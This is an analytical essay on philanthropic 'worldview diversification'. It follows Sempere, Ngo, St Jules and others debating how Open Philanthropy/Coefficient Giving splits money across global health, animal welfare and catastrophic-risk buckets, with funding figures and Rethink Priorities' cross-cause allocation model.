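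Ngo agreed that the outcome was unappealing, but replied that every arrangement has some unappealing outcomes and that moving towards pure maximisation produces more of them. Using a few buckets, chosen by comparing causes, is already a compromise between maximising and ordinary charity, which does far less comparing. Sempere thought this argument did not favour worldview diversification in particular, because a funder wary of extreme conclusions could also refuse to do certain things or optimise less intensely.

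Neither argument settles how much to give up for protection, and neither rules out limited lending. The farm animal bucket could lend, say, up to a tenth of its budget and release each later instalment only if the borrower's predictions had come true. This would keep most of the protection and give the AI risk side a way to get more money by making accurate predictions.

### Whether the buckets traded

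Sempere doubted that worldviews traded with each other at Open Philanthropy, and cited its exit from criminal justice reform as a sign that it did not work like a parliament of worldviews. In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy was inclined to keep funding that cause at the same level for at least several years, to give it a chance to have the hoped-for effects. In late 2021 it spun the programme off as an independent organisation, Just Impact. Sempere would have expected a parliament to trade rather than make such a U-turn, and thought worldview diversification at the foundation was "more like a historical accident." Ngo replied that worldview diversification doesn't replace thinking, and that any scheme will change when the funder has new thoughts.

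Ngo is right that the foundation's exit from criminal justice is compatible with having buckets. The exit is also weak evidence about whether longtermists and near-termists were making deals, because the foundation had funded criminal justice as policy work, largely for practical reasons such as relatively quick results. The better reason to doubt that they were making deals is that the foundation has described how deals might work without announcing one.

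### The money in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's recent giving has changed enough that trades between worldviews might be visible in it. The foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, and over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. Grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million, roughly doubling their share of the total from about 7% to about 15%.

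This looks like the result of both a larger total and a deliberate shift towards AI. The extra $111 million for technical AI safety was only about a third of the growth in overall giving, so no other bucket had to lose money to pay for it. Berger explained that more capable AI had made experimental safety research more tractable, leaving funding and talent as the main bottlenecks. A fairness agreement would also send money to a bucket whose opportunities had improved, but the letter mentions neither such an agreement nor any debt to the other worldviews.

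The commitments to global health are larger still. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. With the $1 billion promised for 2026, that makes $4.5 billion over three years. Four months earlier, the foundation had called the 2026 increase a one-off. Grants have so far been smaller than commitments. By the end of November, GiveWell's recommendations had led to about $373 million in grants during 2026.

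Reid attributed the increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to give faster, and gave two reasons to think this sensible. Because more funding is on the way, the foundation can save lives more cheaply now than it could once many funders compete for the same grants. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use such large sums. Both reasons support banking, and the total is also growing.

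In July Coefficient Giving had given AI as a secondary reason to spend global health money faster. If the world navigates transformative AI safely, it could become so rich that it needs much less global health aid, so a funder who expects this soon should spend "a fixed pot" of global health money sooner. The same forecast makes a loan from global health to AI safety less attractive. People who expect transformative AI soon want to spend on safety before it arrives, and by this reasoning they should want to spend on health before then too, so neither bucket is a natural lender.

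Repayment would also be risky, because the future money depends on what Coefficient Giving called "some extremely volatile assets." Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's projection that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock market listings. Anthropic went public that November. If both buckets rely on such wealth, a crash in AI valuations could leave the borrower unable to pay just when the lender most needs the money.

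The arrangement that most resembles a trade is a pledge described in the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. It now plans, as standard practice, to give any equity it receives from them to the malaria charity. Money spent to reduce catastrophic risks could therefore end up paying for bed nets.

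The stated purpose is to keep the foundation's AI policy work credibly independent by making sure that neither the foundation nor Good Ventures normally keeps a financial interest in the companies. The global health side does not appear to have given anything in return, so this is closer to a gift than a trade. Unlike the 2018 deal, it pays the charity more if the companies become valuable, which could happen whether the risk of catastrophe is rising or falling. The Against Malaria Foundation does not expect cash from it for some time.

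None of these changes required one worldview to give up money now for a promise of more later. Coefficient Giving expected nearly every fund to have a higher budget in 2026, and its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) described an expansion across the whole global health and wellbeing portfolio. Growth makes trade less pressing, but two growing buckets can still gain from a swap. Berger acknowledged that the foundation still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but did not say how it makes them.

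Outsiders cannot tell from the public figures whether a trade took place. In 2018 the foundation published tentative shares for several buckets. The 2025 letter gives the overall total and the technical AI safety figure, but no breakdown by worldview. Even a full breakdown would not be enough to identify a trade, because a bucket might receive more than last year because it borrowed the money, because it won a bet, or because the funders decided it deserved a larger share. To distinguish these cases, outsiders would need to know what each worldview was entitled to before any deal and what it owed afterwards.

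## Whether a funder needs one scale for all causes

Sempere preferred a different solution, in which the funder estimates how much of one cause's good is worth a unit of another's, then moves money until the last dollar spent produces equal value in every cause and every year. In the earlier example, a funder who values one green as much as one red would make both moves of the swap without negotiation.

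Trade between buckets could remove the same inconsistency, but Sempere regarded such solutions as "hacks" and suspected that the flaw pointed to deeper problems with buckets.

### Rates that nobody chose

Sempere objects that under trade, the exchange rate between causes depends on bargaining skill or on how the funder happened to divide the money at the start, rather than on a considered view of their relative value. The result can still be Pareto efficient. Suppose the buckets have settled at a point where, every year, the last unit of money buys either 1 green or 3 reds, and no swap would help both sides. A funder who on reflection values greens and reds equally would still want to move money to red, gaining 3 reds for each green lost. A funder with no view on their relative value would not have this reason to object.

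Sempere illustrated the problem with dangling values by imagining killing every animal except one koala. A funder that reserves a share of its money for animals would then spend that whole share on the koala, although the money could do far more for people. In a milder version, the funder ends up valuing a salmon at 0.01% of a human in some cases and at 10% in others. If it used those two values in successive years, its valuation would change a thousandfold without anyone learning anything about salmon. Sempere called this "pretty inelegant" but acknowledged that other people's sense of elegance might differ.

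Michael St Jules replied that the koala is a problem only for buckets defined by cause. If a bucket is defined by a worldview, that worldview sets the value of a koala relative to a person, and the value does not change when koalas become scarce. Suppose a koala counts as a tenth of a human under an animal-inclusive worldview, and $1 million would improve the koala's life for ten years. That improvement would then be worth one human-year. At $500 per human-year, the same money would improve 2,000 human-years, so the money in the animal-inclusive bucket would go to people.

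This answers the koala case, but the values implied by the funder's overall spending can still drift. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 example, a dollar buys either 1,000 chicken-years or 1/500 of a human-year. If the funder spends the last dollar of both a human-centric bucket and an animal-inclusive bucket at those prices, it acts as though a chicken-year were worth 1/500,000 of a human-year, a value that neither bucket's worldview assigns. If cage-free reforms became ten times as expensive, the implied value would rise to 1/50,000, even though nobody had changed their mind about chickens. This drift is a flaw only if both buckets are supposed to reflect a single set of values.

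The implied rate also depends on how the funder divides causes into buckets. In 2024 the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that the human-centric, near-termist bucket lacks good philosophical foundations, since a near-termist who takes animals seriously might have to put shrimp ahead of poor people. Chappell proposed three other buckets: reducing suffering, reliably building human capacities, and long shots with very large potential benefits. Global health would belong in the second, because healthy people go on to do other good things. Care for the dying would belong in the first, where it would compete with animal welfare.

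The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the second bucket would leave global health work much the same. He argued that a funder trying to build capacity would favour people more able to contribute in future, and might have to either stop focusing on infant mortality or also pay to raise fertility. Chappell answered that saving infants is an extremely cheap way to build capacity. Whoever is right, redrawing the buckets could move a lot of money between causes even if the facts about every grant stayed the same.

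### Two rulers for chickens and people

Richard Ngo thought dangling values might be principled. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. It is fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying every number by the same positive amount and adding a constant doesn't change the agent's choices. Suppose the green side scores three outcomes at 0, 6 and 10. It prefers the middle outcome to an even chance of the best and the worst, because that gamble has an expected score of only 5. If the scores are doubled and increased by 3, they become 3, 15 and 23. The gamble's expected score is now 13, so the green side still prefers the middle outcome.

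If someone adds the green side's scores to the red side's, the result depends on the scale chosen for each side. Suppose one grant is worth 10 to green and nothing to red, and another is worth 8 to red and nothing to green. The first grant wins. Doubling the red scale changes none of the red side's own choices, but it makes the second grant win by 16 to 10. Ngo noted that this is why people with clashing preferences often vote instead of looking for a shared unit of utility.

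So a funder cannot derive a common unit from what each side wants. This is a good objection to the idea that the two sides' preferences determine a correct exchange rate, but a weaker objection to using a rate at all. The funder could pick an arbitrary multiplier and keep it, and Gustafsson's result about moral theories suggests that this is enough to avoid the inconsistency.

The underlying difficulty is intertheoretic comparison, philosophers' term for measuring what is at stake under different moral theories on one scale. In a passage of his doctoral dissertation, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015), William MacAskill separates the problem of when such comparisons are possible and what makes them true from the problem of what to do when they are impossible. St Jules thought that Sempere's proposal assumed away the main challenge,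 because no uncontroversial scale exists and choosing between candidate scales is much the same problem as choosing between the theories.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 update shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose the funder gives the animal-inclusive view a 10% chance of being right and the human-centric view 90%. The first method takes an improved human life as the unit. An improved chicken life is worth 1% of that unit on the animal-inclusive view and nothing on the human-centric view, so it is worth 0.1% of the unit on average. At the prices above, cage-free reforms do 500 times as much good per dollar as helping people.

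The second method takes an improved chicken life as the unit. A human life is worth 100 of these units on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric one. If that number is a billion, the average is about 900 million, and helping people wins easily. It would still win if the funder gave the human-centric view a probability of 10% instead of 90%. The two methods use the same beliefs and prices and differ only in the unit.

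The foundation found the first method more intuitive but had no clear principle for preferring it. It also saw a practical difficulty, because some people take the human-centric view out of distrust for explicit estimates of what animals are worth. Putting a probability on that distrust and using it in an explicit estimate assumes the kind of reasoning they dispute.

### Whether one donor has one set of values

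St Jules argued that anyone who expects to find an uncontroversial scale is committed to at least a minimal moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Sempere denied that he needed moral realism. A moral relativist can notice that Open Philanthropy's money comes from one person with altruistic and broadly consequentialist inclinations, and ask whether buckets are the best way to satisfy those inclinations.

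Ngo replied that one person may have several parts or worldviews, and cannot simply decide how much different outcomes matter. If asked to compare outcomes, Ngo would go through a mental process much like worldview diversification. Sempere had in mind introspecting or estimating how much outcomes matter, much as people estimate probabilities. St Jules thought this still assumed that the donor had a single, coherent set of values to find, when there may be several sets, some incoherent, and no best way to combine them.

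Neither side can settle this question by argument, because the answer depends partly on what a particular donor finds on reflection. The answer matters less for the original flaw than for dangling values. A donor who cannot say whether a green is worth a tenth of a red or ten reds can still see that 1 more green and 5 more reds is an improvement, but has little basis for objecting if the rate between the buckets ends up at 3.

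### Insurance against a bad estimate

Ngo objected to pure maximising, drawing on Karnofsky's warnings about its dangers, and doubted that a funder could avoid them by resolving to maximise correctly. Sempere instead suggested safeguards, such as refusing to commit fraud, which would still let a funder use one exchange rate and take every Pareto improvement it finds.

Such rules protect against the worst things a maximiser might do, but less against an honest mistake about the exchange rate that sends nearly all the money to the wrong cause. Later defences of diversification focus on such mistakes.

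Karthik Tadepalli, who had raised practical objections under Sempere's post, later worked out a mathematical version. Suppose two causes have constant returns, and the funder does not know how much good a dollar does in either. A funder who maximises the expected good should put everything into whichever cause looks better on average. A minimax funder minimises the worst possible loss from choosing badly. Say a dollar does between 0 and 9 units of good in the first cause, and between 0 and 3 in the second. If the first cause gets a share *x* of the money, the funder can lose up to 9(1 − *x*) units per dollar by giving it too little and up to 3*x* by giving it too much. The worst loss is smallest when these two amounts are equal, at *x* = 3/4, where it is 2.25 units per dollar, compared with 3 from spending everything on the first cause.

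When neither cause can do harm, each gets money in proportion to its best case. The split therefore depends heavily on the numbers that are hardest to know, as Tadepalli acknowledged. If one cause's best case is a million times the other's, that cause gets almost all the money, so the method leaves little for global health when a longtermist counts all future generations.

Another objection to this kind of caution is ethical. One commenter compared a 60% chance of helping two people with the certainty of helping one of them, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently cautious donor would choose the certainty, although both people would prefer the gamble because it gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%. Tadepalli replied that risk neutrality also has unpalatable implications, and did not try to persuade anyone to be risk-averse.

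Chappell's 2026 argument relies on human fallibility instead. The main rival to diversification is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option under every theory, weighting the scores by each theory's credibility, and choosing the option with the highest total. Chappell thought this might suit ideal agents but was too risky for people, who often cannot find the error in a plausible chain of reasoning. It is safer to give each credible worldview a share of the resources. If a worldview is included by mistake, only its share is wasted, whereas maximisation could give it the whole budget.

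Chappell accepted that the shares would be somewhat arbitrary and claimed only that it was hard to be confident about what would do better, not that the result would be optimal. When forecasts are good enough, Sempere's swap does better by every worldview's standards. Both defences support keeping several worldviews in the budget, but neither gives a reason to fix each one's yearly spending. A minimax funder planning several years together would take the swap, because having more greens and more reds reduces the possible loss whatever either is worth.

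### Attempts to build the scale

In a March 2024 essay, Sempere called worldview diversification "a mediocre framework" and explained why a replacement would be hard to build outside global health. Animal Charity Evaluators, the nearest equivalent to GiveWell for animals, did not put numbers on the value of the charities it ranked. Longtermist funders had no good way to tell whether one AI safety research agenda was better than another, and relied on the judgement of a small group of leaders. Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective charities, roughly estimated that about half of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025 went to reducing global catastrophic risks (Moore, 2026), the area where estimates of value are weakest.

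The hardest comparison is between years of healthy life and basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of extinction risk. With 8 billion people alive, removing one basis point of risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation, before counting future generations, so a year of life looks negligible beside it. In a footnote to the original post, Sempere pointed out that funders buy speculative work rather than basis points. The effect of that work on the risk is very hard to estimate and could be zero or negative. The true ratio may therefore be much less extreme, but it is also much harder to know.

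Sempere had already tried to get numbers for this kind of work. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers how valuable nine large grants were relative to one another. Five of the researchers produced two 90% ranges for each of five grants, using a different method for each range. In 9 of those 25 pairs the ranges did not overlap, so researchers often contradicted themselves as well as each other. Sempere thought the procedures might be useful for rapid evaluations or for locating disagreements, but for important decisions recommended slower methods, such as modelling how each grant was supposed to have an effect.

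The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute worked on relative value functions, which take any two projects and return a range for the ratio between their values. This keeps information that separate estimates lose. Suppose one AI safety project does either 1 or 1,000 units of good, depending on how dangerous AI is, and another always does twice as much. Their separate ranges, 1 to 1,000 and 2 to 2,000, overlap almost completely, but the ratio is exactly 2. These functions help most when two projects share their main uncertainty. The ratio between either project and a bed net would still vary a thousandfold.

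Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to compare causes, has taken this question furthest. *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* (Davis and Wildeford, 2023) is part of a series that set out to consider alternatives to maximising expected value and to test whether maximising it really favours work on existential risk over everything else. Marcus Davis, who runs the organisation, later used one of its tools to vary only the method of combining a fixed set of moral and factual beliefs. He reported in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* that, depending on the method, at least 75% of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to catastrophic risks.

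Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives the example of a donor with $10 million who has 20% credence in a longtermist worldview and 80% in one that is sceptical of the most optimistic outcomes. Under the longtermist worldview, a biosecurity fund scores about 1.1 × 10³¹ and GiveWell about 20,000. Under the sceptical one, the biosecurity fund scores about −5 × 10²⁹ and GiveWell's score barely changes. If the donor divides the money between the worldviews in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and the biosecurity fund $2 million. If the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness, the biosecurity fund gets everything. With the same scores, it would still get everything at 5% credence in the longtermist worldview, but nothing at 4%. Diminishing returns do little to spread the money across causes. With $100 million and only the longtermist worldview, the model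 divides the money between biosecurity and nuclear safety and gives none to global health.

Rethink Priorities (2026) launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May to divide donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It estimated that only 2% of effective altruists' priority-setting effort in 2025 went to comparing interventions across causes. Its model first estimates each fund's results in the fund's own terms, such as years of chicken suffering averted. It then converts those results into a common unit under each of 14 worldviews, which have their own moral weights and attitudes to risk. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money. It does this with six methods of combining the worldviews and takes a weighted average of the results.

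This is close to what Sempere wanted in one respect, because all the funds are compared under every worldview and no cause has a guaranteed budget. But each worldview has its own scale, and there is no common one. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* recommends prioritizing bargaining methods, as in a moral parliament, so that no extreme view can dominate. The final exchange rate between a hen and a person therefore depends partly on a simulated negotiation. Sempere would presumably call that rate dangling too, although anyone can inspect the rules that produced it.

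The cost of such work is a weak objection to it. Rethink Priorities overstates its case when it says that, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, a 0.001% improvement could justify a million-dollar investment in modelling, since 0.001% of $500 million is only $5,000. But a 0.2% improvement in the use of $500 million would repay the million. Even if the work cost $10 million, the top of Sempere's guess, a foundation with $10 billion would recover that from a 0.1% improvement. The fund itself is still small, having distributed just over $700,000 in its first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

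The quality of the inputs is a more serious worry. Nick Laing, commenting on the launch, thought the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, which matters in a model with so many subjective choices. Davis disputed that description, though not the possibility of bias, and said that publishing the assumptions lets critics object to particular ones. Another commenter objected that the fund's public quiz offered no value for a shrimp between zero and 0.1% of a human's, while someone who went by the number of neurons would put it at about a millionth. Those two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, as do the two values of salmon in Sempere's example.
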